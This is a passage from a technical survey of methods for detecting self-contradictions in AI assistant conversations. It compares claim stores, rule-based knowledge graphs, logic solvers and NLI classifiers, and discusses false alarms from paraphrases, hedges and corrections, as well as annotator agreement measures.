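| Gaussian mixture clusters | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.87 | 0.82 |

The filter lowered recall by at most five percentage points. It raised precision by removing some pairs that GPT-4o mini would have wrongly flagged, but more than half of the remaining flags were still counted as wrong. Some of these may have been real conflicts, since the answer key included only conflicts between a document and its own altered version.

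Most of the saving came from the similarity search, which had already removed about 98% of the pairs. That search would probably miss more contradictions in a transcript. An altered document is easy to match with its original because they are nearly the same apart from the contradiction. An assistant might say that hand luggage can't contain more than 100 ml of any liquid, and much later suggest packing a full-size bottle of sunscreen in a cabin bag. Those two claims share few words, and the search could easily rank other claims about sunscreen as closer matches.

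Repetition causes another problem. If an assistant says six times that the museum is closed on Mondays, the five nearest neighbours of each statement may be the other five, which would leave the recommendation to visit on Monday off their lists. Merging repeated claims before the search would prevent this, as long as the software recorded every turn in which each claim appeared.

### What isolated claims lose

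*VISTA* keeps a claim store, a running list of the assistant's earlier claims. A language model checks each new claim against the whole store and a reference document, rather than comparing claims in pairs. It marks a claim as verified if either source directly supports it, and sorts the rest into four groups: contradicted claims, claims lacking evidence, abstentions such as "I don't know", and out-of-scope claims, which are mainly opinions and personal experiences. Verified and out-of-scope claims are added to the store before the next turn.

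These storage rules suit VISTA's main purpose, checking answers against a document, but they work poorly for detecting self-contradiction. Without a document about the museum, the claim that it is closed on Mondays would lack evidence and never be stored. VISTA would then have no earlier claim to compare with the later recommendation to visit on Monday. A detector of self-contradiction should store everything the assistant asserts, whether or not there is evidence for it.

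VISTA tested contradiction detection on 500 dialogues, half of them contradictory, from Sato and colleagues' dataset of model-written replies to follow-up questions. The table gives each model's F1.

| Model | Claims alone | Claims and dialogue | Claims and dialogue, without the store | Plain judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 24.9 | 86.1 | 85.1 | 89.1 |
| GPT-4o | 72.7 | 82.0 | 76.2 | 74.5 |
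| DeepSeek-V3 | 34.6 | 72.7 | 50.0 | 65.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 60.6 | 74.6 | 69.9 | 71.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6 | 42.7 | 19.1 | 67.0 |

GPT-5 found only 15.2% of the contradictions when it was given the claims without the dialogue. The missing dialogue may explain this. For example, the assistant's brother lives out of town in one claim and in the city in another, but only the dialogue shows that both claims are about the same brother. A model that reads the claims carefully in isolation should call them compatible, which may be why GPT-5 did so much worse than GPT-4o. The storage rules may also have kept some earlier claims out of the comparison.

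Adding the dialogue to the verification and sorting prompts improved every model's results. Whether the claims helped further depended on the model. Based on the reported precision and recall, GPT-4o found 207 of the 250 contradictions with claims and dialogue, compared with 159 as a plain judge. But it wrongly flagged 48 of the 250 dialogues without contradictions, compared with 18 as a plain judge. In ordinary transcripts, where contradictions are rare, its flags as a plain judge would be more likely to be correct, despite the lower F1.

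DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3 32B benefited more clearly from separate claims, finding more contradictions with fewer false alarms. GPT-5 found almost the same number of contradictions with claims (216) as without (217), but the claims raised its false alarms from 20 to 36. Flagging every dialogue would have given an F1 of 66.7, so Llama 3.1 8B's score as a plain judge is less impressive than it looks.

The store itself made a large difference for DeepSeek-V3 but almost none for GPT-5. Weaker models apparently need help finding the relevant earlier statement. Stronger models might need that help too in a 100-turn transcript, but this test used casual chats, so it doesn't show whether they do.

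### Rules in place of a judge

Shil and Samui's SKG-Eval system uses fixed rules to decide whether claims conflict. A language model first converts each turn into triples of subject, relation and object, such as (skipping breakfast, slows, metabolism). It labels each triple by the kind of information it contains, such as a definition, an effect or a quantity, and labels the relation as exclusive or additive. "Was born in" is exclusive because a person has only one birthplace, while "has visited" is additive.

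The triples form a graph, with subjects and objects as points and relations as the lines between them. If the similarity between a new subject's embedding and an existing one is at least 0.80 (1 means identical), the software treats them as the same point. It compares each new triple with older triples attached to that point, checking the following rules in order until one applies.

| Rule | What triggers it | Confidence that there is a conflict |
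|---|---|---|
| Negation | Only one relation contains a word such as "not" or "never", and the objects are similar | 0.95 |
| Antonyms | The relations are opposites on a fixed list, such as "increases" and "decreases" | 0.88 |
| Numbers | The relations are similar and the numbers differ | 0.92 |
| Exclusive values | The relations are nearly the same and exclusive, but the values differ | Higher for less similar values |
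| Semantic drift | The relations are fairly similar and the objects somewhat different | 0.45, or more for very different objects |

Before applying the number rule, the software skips pairs it treats as claims that cannot be compared, such as a fact and a piece of advice. It also ignores claims the user has asked to change.

Suppose the assistant first says that skipping breakfast slows metabolism and later says that it has no effect on metabolic rate. The word "no" appears in only one relation and the objects are similar, so the negation rule flags a contradiction. SKG-Eval then reports the two triples and the name of the rule, so a reviewer can check the flag.

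The rules can also flag claims that don't contradict each other. If an assistant says a museum has 3 floors and later says it has 12 galleries, the two claims use the same relation with different numbers. The number rule requires only slight similarity between the objects, so it could well flag this pair with a confidence of 0.92.

The semantic-drift rule is looser still. In one of Shil and Samui's examples, it flags the statement that carbohydrates are the preferred fuel source, which contradicts nothing earlier in the conversation. They describe the penalty as mild and say the turn passes. But the logic score is 1 minus the confidence, here 0.55, and under their published rules any turn with a logic score below 0.60 fails.

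### How well do the rules work?

Shil and Samui tested SKG-Eval on conversations designed around its rules. One session each covered negation, antonyms, numbers and a change the user requested, and two covered semantic drift. The table gives the F1 for three of the five categories they scored, and the average for all five. The other systems are ECoh, a small model that rates coherence, and GPT-4o with different prompts.

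| Detector | Numbers | Antonyms | Negation | Average of five categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SKG-Eval | 71 | 77 | 89 | 79.8 |
| GPT-4o with the full history | 47 | 59 | 62 | 60.4 |
| GPT-4o with the current turn only | 34 | 47 | 49 | 47.8 |
| GPT-4o through DeepEval, a testing framework | 31 | 39 | 42 | 41.8 |
| ECoh | 28 | 35 | 38 | 38.2 |

Removing a rule mostly lowered the score in its own category. For example, F1 for negation fell from 89 to 41 without the negation rule. The rules therefore do what Shil and Samui intended, but the comparison with other systems is weak evidence that SKG-Eval would outperform them on ordinary transcripts.

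The six sessions are too few and match the rules too closely for that. A single planted contradiction can't produce an F1 of 71, so the scores must come from additional material that the paper doesn't describe, perhaps several versions of each session. In one of the semantic-drift sessions, a detector is supposed to flag a contradiction when a speaker says "I wash dirty dishes" and then "I sweep the kitchen floor." These statements are compatible, so a detector that correctly ignored them would lose points.

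The full-history prompt instructed GPT-4o to give the latest reply one score from 1 to 5 for relevance, accuracy and consistency. A reply could contradict an earlier turn and still earn a middling score for being relevant and well written. A prompt only about contradictions would probably have worked better.

In a separate test of overall conversation quality, Shil and Samui replaced the rules with an entailment classifier, and the correlation between SKG-Eval's scores and human ratings fell from 0.74 to 0.65. This suggests that the rules are useful, but it doesn't show how many contradictions either version found.

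Shil and Samui present their method as an alternative to LLM judges, and its final comparison uses no language model. But a language model extracts and labels the triples, and the labels determine which rules can apply. If it labels "is closed on" as additive, the rule for exclusive values can't flag a change from Monday to Tuesday. If it labels one triple as fact and the other as advice, most of the rules don't apply. Choosing these labels requires judgement about meaning, just as deciding whether two claims contradict each other would.

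The extraction prompt is also more limited than VISTA's. It requires consistent names across turns but includes only the current turn's text. It also forbids inference, so the model shouldn't extract the presupposition that a museum recommended for Monday is open on Monday. Shil and Samui themselves name faulty extraction as the most common cause of errors.

Their claim that the scores are deterministic holds only if the triples stay the same. They ran the extraction model at temperature zero, but Ayyagari found that judge models still changed some verdicts at that setting, and an extraction model could vary in the same way.

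SKG-Eval's clearest advantage is its cost, which Shil and Samui put at $0.71 for 1,000 turns, compared with $27.10 for a GPT-4o judge with the full history. The extraction model reads each turn once, while the judge has to read more text as the conversation grows. An auditor could use the rules to search many transcripts cheaply and have a judge review what they flag.

### When three claims conflict only together

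Even a perfect comparison of pairs would miss a joint inconsistency. Suppose an assistant helping with a trip makes these claims in different turns:

- You arrive on Sunday.
- The tour is the day after you arrive.
- The tour is on Tuesday.

Any two of these can be true together. For instance, the last two are both true if the user arrives on Monday. But if the user arrives on Sunday and the tour is the next day, the tour must be on Monday.

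*Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) proves that a set of claims can be inconsistent even when every pair in it is compatible. For example, suppose three guests share two hotel rooms, and an assistant says that Ana and Ben are in different rooms, that Ben and Carla are in different rooms, and that Ana and Carla are in different rooms. Any two of these claims can be true together, but all three can't.

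Some joint inconsistencies involve many more claims. For example, an assistant might describe a walking route that passes ten landmarks and returns to the first, saying whether each landmark is on the same side of the river as the next. The route ends on the side where it started, so it must cross the river an even number of times. If the assistant describes an odd number of crossings, the ten claims can't all be true, although any nine of them can.

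Checking every possible group of claims is infeasible, because the 400 claims in the example transcript form more than 10 million groups of three. QXR, a method by He and colleagues, instead uses a language model to judge whether all the claims in a set can be true together, and narrows the search based on the answers. It looks for a minimal conflict, which is a contradictory set of claims that becomes consistent if any one of them is removed.

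Suppose the three claims about the trip appear alongside a fourth, that the hotel has a pool. The search could go like this:

1. The model judges all four claims together and reports a conflict.
2. The software splits them into two halves, with the first two claims in one and the claims about Tuesday and the pool in the other. The model finds each half consistent, so the conflict must involve both.
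3. The software keeps the first half and adds only the claim about Tuesday. The conflict remains, so the pool is irrelevant.
4. The software keeps the claim about Tuesday and tests it with each of the first two claims separately. Both pairs are consistent, so the conflict needs all three claims.

With a perfectly reliable judge, finding a conflict among three of 400 claims this way would take roughly a few dozen questions. But the first question requires the model to judge all 400 claims at once, and if it wrongly judges them consistent, the search never begins.

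After finding a conflict, QXR deletes one of the claims and checks the remaining set again. This is useful for repairing a set of claims, but it can undercount contradictions because, as with redact-and-retry, deleting a claim can hide other conflicts.

He et al. tested seven models on sets of about 30 claims from two fact-checking collections, VitaminC and FEVER. Each method had to make the sets consistent by removing as few claims as possible, and F1 measures how well it chose which claims to keep. On VitaminC, QXR's F1 scores ranged from 0.960 to 0.981. Asking the same models to choose the largest consistent subset in one step gave lower scores, from 0.611 to 0.954, mostly because the models removed too many claims.

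As a baseline, keeping every claim would have scored about 0.92 on VitaminC, where a set had 28 claims on average and about four had to be removed. Six of the seven models scored below that when asked directly. With QXR, all seven scored above it, though by less than the raw scores suggest. On FEVER, Claude Opus 4.6 did better when asked directly (0.989) than with QXR (0.964).

VitaminC doesn't test joint inconsistency, because every planted conflict in it is between two claims. The results show that QXR can locate conflicts in a larger set, but not how well it would find cases like the Sunday arrival.

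### Checking claims with a logic solver

A logic solver is a program that works out whether a set of formulas can all be true. The trip needs only three:

- arrival = Sunday
- tour = arrival + 1 day
- tour = Tuesday

The solver derives from the first two formulas that the tour is on Monday, which contradicts the third. Many solvers can also report an "unsatisfiable core", a subset of the formulas that cannot all be true together. Here the core is all three formulas.

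Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan (2026), in *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning*, used solvers to check answers to related questions. They wrote 390 case files describing situations such as scheduling problems and rules about who may access what. For each question, a model judged whether a statement followed from the case file, contradicted it or was undetermined. A language model translated the answers into formulas, and a solver checked them together with the facts in the file. When the solver found a conflict, the model received the unsatisfiable core and tried to revise its answer.

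When DeepSeek-R1 answered each question separately, 56% of its sets of answers were consistent. Adding the solver check raised this to 88%, and revising the conflicting answers raised it to 94%. The accuracy of individual answers rose from 80% to 85%.

Resampling helped much less with consistency. When DeepSeek-R1 answered each question 20 times and took the majority answer, accuracy reached 86%, but only 63% of the sets were consistent. Majority voting treats each question separately, so the chosen answers can still conflict.

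Salla and colleagues' method changes or withdraws answers that the solver rejects, and the solver then determines whether the result is consistent. A large improvement is therefore almost guaranteed, and the rise to 94% doesn't measure how well solvers detect contradictions. The starting figure of 56% is more informative about the model, but it also reflects answers that conflict only with the case file, which aren't self-contradictions. To detect self-contradictions, the solver would have to check the assistant's claims against each other, leaving out the case file.

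A solver also needs correct formulas. Salla and colleagues checked a sample by hand and judged 91% to 95% of the translations correct, depending on the type of case. At those rates, 400 claims would yield 20 to 36 faulty formulas, any of which could create a false conflict or hide a real one. Accuracy would probably be lower in ordinary conversation, which is less precise than a case file.

Ordinary conversation also relies on knowledge that nobody states. A solver can't find the conflict between turns 1 and 2 of the museum transcript without a formula encoding the fact that people can't visit a closed museum. Solvers therefore seem best suited to dates, quantities, schedules and explicit rules, where the software can supply most of this knowledge in advance.

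### When the record is consistent but the answer isn't

An assistant can contradict its claim store even when the store is consistent. Kawada (2026), in *Residual Drift Dominates Contradiction in Multi-Turn Constraint Reasoning*, studied this problem with DRIFT-Bench, a set of 816 puzzles about schedules, seating plans and similar arrangements. The user adds constraints over four to ten turns, and after each turn the assistant has to propose a complete arrangement that satisfies all the constraints so far.

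Software records the constraints in a ledger, and a solver separately checks whether they can all be satisfied and whether the assistant's proposed arrangement satisfies them. Kawada calls it a contradiction when the constraints can't all be satisfied, and "satisfiable drift" when they can but the arrangement violates them. For example, if the assistant confirms that Bob is unavailable on Tuesday and later schedules him for Tuesday, the ledger is still consistent but the schedule violates it.

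Kawada tested four open models with a repair step, in which they received a description of what had gone wrong and could try again. Drift accounted for 98.1% to 100% of the remaining errors. Qwen3-8B made 3,970 drift errors, and its ledger was consistent in every case.

This breakdown covers only the method with repair, so repair might have removed the contradictions and left the drift. But inconsistent ledgers were also rare during the repair attempts. Across all attempts with Qwen3-8B, the solver found one inconsistent ledger and 12,089 arrangements that violated a consistent one.

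The design of the puzzles explains much of this imbalance. Kawada made the user's constraints compatible in every puzzle, so a ledger that recorded them correctly could never become inconsistent. The result therefore doesn't mean that assistants rarely contradict themselves. DRIFT-Bench counts both self-contradictions and forgotten instructions as drift. For example, scheduling Bob for Tuesday is a self-contradiction if the assistant had said he was unavailable then, but a forgotten instruction if only the user had said so.

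The problem grew as constraints accumulated. Even with repair, the accuracy of gpt-oss-120b, the largest model tested, fell from 93% at the first turn to 40% at the tenth. Telling a model that its answer conflicted with the ledger often didn't help. After being told, Qwen3-8B produced a correct arrangement only 4.0% of the time, and gpt-oss-20b did so 33.3% of the time.

A detector with a claim store has to compare every new answer with the store, including timetables, seating plans and code. An extraction step that looks only for ordinary sentences could skip a timetable. It would need to turn each entry into a claim, such as "Bob is scheduled for Tuesday", before the detector could find a conflict.

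## Why do paraphrases, hedges and corrections cause false alarms?

Turns 1 and 3 of the museum transcript give the same closing day in different words, turn 4 contains a hedge, and turn 5 is a correction. Each can cause a false alarm for a different reason and needs its own remedy.

### Negation words and paraphrases

An assistant might say in turn 1 that the city museum is closed on Mondays and in turn 3 that it never opens on Mondays. The two sentences mean the same thing, but an entailment classifier may flag them as contradictory because the second contains "never".

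Classifiers pick up this habit from their training data. Bowman and colleagues asked crowd workers to write captions that were definitely false, and an easy way to do that is to add a negation. Given a caption about a woman selling bamboo sticks, one worker wrote that a woman is not taking money for any of her sticks. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, searched for such telltale words by calculating the pointwise mutual information between each word and each label:

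PMI(word, label) = log { p(word, label) ÷ [p(word) × p(label)] }

The score is above zero if the word and the label occur together more often than they would by chance. For example, if 2% of captions contained "never", a third of captions were contradictions, and 1.6% were contradictions containing "never", the score would be log(0.016 ÷ 0.0067), or about 0.88. In the real data, "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" were strong signs of contradiction. So was "cat", probably because so many of the photos showed dogs.

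Gururangan and colleagues then trained a simple classifier on the workers' sentences without the sentences they were supposed to contradict or follow from. It labelled 67.0% of the photo captions correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI, a later collection with more varied writing, it got 52% to 54% right. The best of three full NLI models scored 93.4% on the captions that the simple classifier got right and 72.7% on the rest. Those models are long out of date, but many newer classifiers are still trained on the same collections.

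Paraphrases containing a negation word are rare in this material. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) used a version of MultiNLI in which only 1,521 of 206,175 training examples (0.7%) were entailments containing one of the four negation words. Standard models tended to do worst on neutral pairs containing one of these words. A remark that the museum has no café could therefore also cause a false alarm, even though it is unrelated to the closing day.

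The problem also occurs outside English. In the Indonesian dataset *IndoNLI* (2021), the three words most closely tied to contradiction were all negations in sentences written by lay people, but only one of the top three words was a negation in sentences written by experts. More careful writing evidently weakens the cue, though it costs more.

Paraphrasing can change a model's verdict even when no negation is involved. *Evaluating Paraphrastic Robustness in Textual Entailment Models* (2023) found that models changed more of their predictions when both sentences were paraphrased than when only one was. GPT-3 was clearly more accurate than BERT, an older and smaller model, but changed its predictions on more of the paraphrased examples. Overall accuracy hardly changed, because the new errors and new correct answers roughly cancelled out.

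A newer test suggests that negation is the hardest kind of rewording. In *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025) had GPT-4o rewrite summaries in seven ways that should preserve their accuracy, such as simplifying them or substituting synonyms, and checked whether six automatic measures still gave them similar scores for consistency with the source. Scores from MiniCheck, a fact-checking model with 7 billion parameters, barely changed for most rewrites but were less stable for equivalent negations, especially in legal texts. UniEval, another measure, failed on these negations in all three collections. A lower score means that the measure found less support for the summary, not that it detected a contradiction. The test did not include current general-purpose LLM judges, which may well handle negation better.

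Fixed rules can also mistake a paraphrase for a contradiction. The negation rule in Shil and Samui's SKG-Eval would flag the triples (museum, is closed on, Monday) and (museum, does not open on, Monday), because the objects match and only one relation contains a negation word.

One remedy is to change the training data, though Gururangan and colleagues warn against just deleting the easy examples. If the contradictions that contain "no" were removed, the word would appear mostly in neutral and entailed sentences, which would be a new cue. Spreading negation words evenly across the labels would be better. If the classifier is already trained, software can reword both claims without negation, for example as "open from Tuesday to Sunday", and keep the flag only if the classifier still finds a contradiction. But the rewording could lose a negation that matters. If it turned "never closes on Mondays"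 into "closed on Mondays", the software would miss a real contradiction.

### How much does a hedge take back?

Turn 4 is harmless both because it hedges and because it is about other museums. The table keeps the same museum throughout to isolate the effect of hedging.

| Later statement | Does it contradict "The city museum is closed on Mondays"? |
|---|---|
| The city museum is open on Mondays. | Yes |
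| I think the city museum is open on Mondays. | Yes, though the assistant is less committed to it |
| The city museum may be open on Mondays. | No, but the assistant is less sure than it was |
| I don't know whether the city museum opens on Mondays. | No, but the assistant earlier spoke as if it knew |

A detector that ignores hedges will treat "may be open" like "is open" and raise a false alarm. But if it skips every hedged sentence, it will miss contradictions such as "The city museum is closed on Mondays" followed later by "I think the city museum is open on Mondays." In ordinary speech, "I think" often just makes a claim more polite.

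Linguists study this as speaker commitment, the degree to which a speaker vouches for something. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) summarises several of the main results. The CommitmentBank (de Marneffe, Simons and Tonhauser, 2019) records how commitment varies when a clause appears under a negation, a modal word such as "may", a question or a condition. Also in 2019, Ross and Pavlick tested people and BERT on 1,500 sentence pairs with 137 verbs. Both tended to treat the verbs as veridical, which means taking the clause after the verb to be true.

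That tendency works fairly well for "I think" but causes false alarms with reported speech. If the assistant says that a guidebook claims the museum is open on Mondays, a classifier may treat the guidebook's claim as the assistant's own. In a 2024 test by Basmov and colleagues, also summarised in *Hearsay or Fact?*, verbs like "claims" and words like "reportedly" also disrupted LLMs' entailment judgements.

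The verb used to state a belief can greatly affect how accurately an LLM recognizes that belief. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (2026) tested ten LLMs with statements such as "I believe that X", followed by the question "Do I believe that X?" The right answer is always yes, whether or not X is true. The test combined each of 500 true and 500 false versions of X with 18 expressions, from "I am certain" to "I was told". Depending on the expression, average accuracy ranged from 50 percentage points higher on the true versions to 14 points higher on the false ones. With negated verbs such as "don't think", the usual advantage for true statements shrank sharply or reversed.

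The models evidently confused what the speaker believed with what was true. A contradiction judge could make the same mistake with an assistant's hedged statements. If a museum is closed on Mondays, the judge could overlook that the assistant had said "I think the museum is open on Mondays." The test used single sentences from a user, so it doesn't show how often this happens in transcripts.

A sensible remedy is to store the degree of commitment with each claim, for example as asserted, believed, possible, reported or unknown. Existing claim stores only partly do this. SKG-Eval labels hypotheticals but has no label for confidence. It also applies its negation and antonym rules before checking that two claims have the same label, so a hypothetical such as "if the museum didn't close on Mondays" could still trigger the negation rule.

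*VISTA* leaves expressions of uncertainty out of its claim store. Suppose an assistant says it has no information about a museum's hours and later says it had the official timetable all along. The store contains nothing that conflicts with the second statement, so VISTA could miss the contradiction unless it also received the dialogue.

### Is a weaker claim a contradiction?

Suppose the assistant says that school groups are the main cause of the queues at the museum, and later calls them one of several causes. *RankJudge* counts this kind of shift as a self-contradiction, but de Marneffe and colleagues' definition excludes it because both statements can easily be true. A detector that flags the shift therefore raises a false alarm only under the second definition.

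The argument for counting an unexplained weakening of a claim as a contradiction is that people act on the strength of a claim. A visitor who has heard that school groups are the main cause might plan to arrive after school hours, but that may not help much if there are several other causes. Someone who still believed in a main cause would normally mention it, so the weaker wording suggests that the assistant has changed its position without saying so. *RankJudge*'s instructions for conversations without mistakes accordingly require the assistant to keep the "scope, strength, and qualifiers" of its earlier claims, or to explain what has changed.

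An assistant may change its emphasis only because the user asked a different question. For example, it may name the main cause when asked what to fix first, but list every cause when asked for a full account. Counting this as a contradiction would penalise answers that are both true and useful. It would also make the contradiction rate hard to interpret, because the rate would mix small changes of emphasis with outright reversals.

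*RankJudge*'s evasion category includes answers that hedge on the central claim. An answer that silently weakens an earlier claim can look the same, which might partly explain why the weakest judges labeled many contradictions as evasion.

The stricter definition seems better for counting contradictions, with weakened claims listed separately for anyone who cares about them. It still counts many changes of qualifier as contradictions. For example, if the assistant first says school groups are the only cause of the queues and later says they are one of several causes, the two statements can't both be true.

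### Corrections and changes of plan

Suppose an assistant says that a museum is closed on Mondays, then in turn 5 says that it was wrong and the museum is open on Mondays. The extraction step may keep the new claim but drop the admission of error. The detector then compares "closed on Mondays" with "open on Mondays" and flags a contradiction, even though the assistant was right to correct itself.

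Shil and Samui's revision filter deals with a related case, in which the user asks for the change. In their coffee-brand example, the user asks to change the slogan from "Morning Spark: Fueling your day" to "Morning Spark: Relax and unwind". The filter works in three steps:

1. The software checks whether the user's message is a request for a revision, from phrases such as "change that to" or "instead use".
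2. If it is, the software looks for the older claims that the request replaces, here the triple linking the brand to its first slogan.
3. It leaves those claims out of the comparison for that turn, before any of the contradiction rules run.

The filter examines the user's message, so it misses corrections that the assistant makes unprompted. It also would not count a question like "Are you sure about Mondays?" as a request for a revision. The correction in turn 5 could therefore still cause a false alarm.

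The exemption also lasts for only one turn. The old slogan stays in the graph, and the published algorithm starts comparing new claims with it again as soon as the user sends a message that isn't a revision request. If the assistant then repeats the new slogan, the rules can flag the change as a contradiction. Marking the old claim as permanently replaced would prevent this. Shil and Samui devoted one of their six test sessions to revisions but reported no separate detection score for it, so how often either error occurs is unknown.

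The filter can also hide a real contradiction. Suppose the assistant has said that the museum is closed on Mondays, and the user writes, "Change my visit to Monday morning instead." The assistant replies that the visit is now on Monday morning, when the museum is open. The user's request changes the visit but not the museum's opening hours. If the software treats the request as replacing every earlier claim about the museum and Mondays, it discards the claim that the museum is closed and misses the contradiction.

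A safer filter would exempt only things the user can decide, such as plans, preferences and the name of the user's own brand. For the assistant's corrections, it should require both an admission and an identifiable earlier claim. A phrase like "to clarify" isn't enough, since an assistant can use it to introduce a reversal that it never admits. After a valid correction, the corrected claim becomes the current one. If the assistant said in a sixth turn, without further comment, that the museum is closed on Mondays, that would contradict turn 5.

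### When an explanation would remove the conflict

Some pairs of claims look contradictory only because the detector receives them without their context. For example, an assistant might say that a museum is closed on Mondays and later say that it will be open on the Monday of the user's visit. These claims are compatible if that Monday is a public holiday and the assistant has explained that the museum opens on holiday Mondays.

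*Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs* (Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas, 2026) tested whether models could explain how seemingly contradictory statements could both be true. In one example, Cassie hates coffee but buys it every day, which is consistent if her job includes buying coffee for her coworkers.

They used 275 pairs from MultiNLI for which "contradiction" had been the most common choice among 100 annotators. None of the pairs was unanimous, and on average 62% of the annotators had chosen that label. An LLM judge, Gemma 4 31B, agreed that 195 of the pairs were contradictory, and these became the test. Thirteen models wrote an explanation for each pair, which succeeded if it met two conditions:

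- The explanation doesn't contradict the first statement.
- The first statement and the explanation together entail the second statement.

GPT-5.6 Sol did best, with a success rate of 62.6%. More reasoning didn't seem to help, since doubling the length of a model's output was associated with 44% lower odds of success, even after controlling for the model and the pair's difficulty. The judge's verdicts are only roughly reliable. Two of the researchers checked 104 explanations and agreed on 79, and the judge matched their verdict on 82.3% of those 79.

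A detector could use this method to look for an explanation before it reports a contradiction. But the results suggest that accepting any explanation would excuse far too many contradictions. A detector only needs to find the two statements compatible, which is easier than making one entail the other, so even more than 62.6% of such pairs might pass. These pairs were disputed, though, and clearer contradictions should be harder to explain away. Chan and colleagues found that the odds of success fell by about 13% for every ten additional annotators who had called a pair contradictory.

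The explanations are also hypothetical, because nobody checks whether Cassie really buys coffee for her coworkers. In the museum example, a model could easily invent a public holiday that nobody had mentioned. An auditor should therefore accept an explanation only if the detector can quote support for it from the transcript. This rule will leave some false alarms, since people don't always say what they both know.

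### Test pairs for both errors

A guard against false alarms can also remove correct flags, which is easy to overlook when measuring only precision. The detector in the earlier example finds 40 of 50 contradictions and raises 95 false alarms. If a new guard removed 47 of the false alarms and 10 of the correct flags, precision would rise from about 30% to 38%, but the number of missed contradictions would double from 10 to 20. That change may suit someone who reads every flag, but probably not someone looking for rare and serious contradictions.

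Measuring both effects requires pairing each harmless example with a similar one that is contradictory. *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference* (2018) used automatically generated examples to test models separately on negation, antonyms, numbers and other sources of error. The table applies the same idea to conversations and uses the stricter definition, under which a merely weaker claim is not a contradiction.

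| Cause | Earlier claim | Harmless later turn | Contradictory later turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | The museum is closed on Mondays. | The museum never opens on Mondays. | The museum never closes on Mondays. |
| Hedge | The museum is closed on Mondays. | The museum may be open on Mondays. | I think the museum is open on Mondays. |
| Weaker claim | School groups are the main cause of the queues. | School groups are one of several causes of the queues. | School groups are only a minor cause of the queues. |
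| Correction | The museum is closed on Mondays. | I was wrong earlier: the museum is open on Mondays. | As I said earlier, the museum is open on Mondays. |
| User's request | The museum is closed on Tuesdays, and your visit is on Wednesday. | Your visit is now on Thursday. (The user asked to move it to Thursday.) | Your visit is now on Tuesday, when the museum is open. (The user asked to move it to Tuesday.) |
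| Missing context | The museum is closed on Mondays. | The museum is open this Monday. (The assistant has explained that it opens on public holidays, and this Monday is one.) | The museum is open this Monday. (Nobody has mentioned a holiday.) |

In each row, the two later turns share as many words as possible, so that a detector can't succeed by reacting to "never" or "earlier". Each turn should appear in a full conversation, because the last two rows make no sense without the surrounding messages.

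The detector gets credit for a row only if it flags the contradictory turn and not the harmless one. Flagging everything or nothing therefore scores zero, and random guessing scores 25%. False alarms and missed contradictions should also be reported separately for each cause, with each guard switched on and off, because a guard for corrections might also affect the results for hedges. Twenty versions of each row, on subjects other than museums, would give 240 later turns, few enough to check every label by hand.

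## How well do detectors agree with human annotators, and annotators with each other?

Precision and recall measure how well a detector agrees with human labels, so they will be misleading if annotators disagree about what counts as a contradiction or miss some of the contradictions in a transcript. Interpreting these scores therefore requires knowing how often annotators agree with each other.

### Raw agreement, kappa and alpha

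Raw agreement is the share of items to which two annotators, or an annotator and a detector, give the same label. When contradictions are rare, a detector can score high on this measure without finding any. In the earlier example of 1,000 pairs of claims, of which 50 are contradictory, the detector correctly flags 40 pairs and correctly leaves 855 unflagged. It therefore agrees with the human labels on 89.5% of pairs, while a detector that never flags anything would agree on 95%.

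Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two sides would reach by chance:

κ = (P_o − P_e) ÷ (1 − P_e)

P_o is the raw agreement, here 0.895. P_e is the agreement expected if the detector and the annotators each flagged pairs at random, at their actual rates. The detector flags 13.5% of pairs and the annotators 5%, so by chance both would flag 0.135 × 0.05, or about 0.7% of pairs, and both would pass 0.865 × 0.95, or about 82.2%. Together these give a P_e of 0.8285, and kappa is (0.895 − 0.8285) ÷ (1 − 0.8285), or 0.39. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Fleiss' kappa applies the same idea to more than two annotators.

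Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − D_o ÷ D_e

D_o is the observed disagreement, and D_e is the disagreement expected if someone pooled all the labels and paired them at random. Alpha works with any number of annotators and with missing labels, which helps when each annotator reads only some of the transcripts. It can also give some disagreements more weight than others.

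| Detector | Raw agreement | Kappa | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags 40 of 50 contradictions, with 95 false alarms | 89.5% | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| Never flags anything | 95.0% | 0 | −0.03 |

Kappa depends on the base rate. The first detector's kappa would be 0.70 if its recall and specificity stayed the same but 500 of the 1,000 pairs were contradictory. A kappa from a balanced benchmark therefore can't be compared with one from ordinary transcripts.

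Reporting agreement on contradictions alone also helps. This is twice the number of pairs both sides flagged, divided by their total number of flags. Here that is 2 × 40 ÷ (135 + 50), or 0.43, the same as F1. The formula also works for two human annotators, since it doesn't treat either one's labels as correct.

Higher raw agreement does not always mean higher kappa. The LLM judge used by Abdulhai and colleagues agreed with people more often on casual chats than on student conversations (94% compared with 90%), but its kappa was lower for the casual chats (0.470 compared with 0.713).

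### How far do people agree?

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) found that people disagree about NLI labels in ways that collecting more labels doesn't resolve. Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) also found lasting disagreement when they built ChaosNLI, a dataset with many labels for each sentence pair. Some of this disagreement is carelessness, but careful readers can also differ over whether two sentences describe the same event, such as when one says a boat sank in the Pacific and the other says a boat sank in the Atlantic.

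People disagree even about contradictions that somebody wrote on purpose. Nie and colleagues asked three annotators to check about 6,300 of the conversations that crowd workers wrote for DECODE.

| Annotators who saw a contradiction | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| None | 7.7% |
| One of three | 7.9% |
| Two of three | 19.2% |
| All three | 65.3% |

In nearly one in six conversations, most annotators saw no contradiction where the writer had intended one. These figures imply that two annotators would agree on about 82% of the conversations, which gives a Fleiss' kappa of roughly 0.42. The kappa would probably have been higher if the annotators had also judged plainly consistent conversations, which are easier to agree on.

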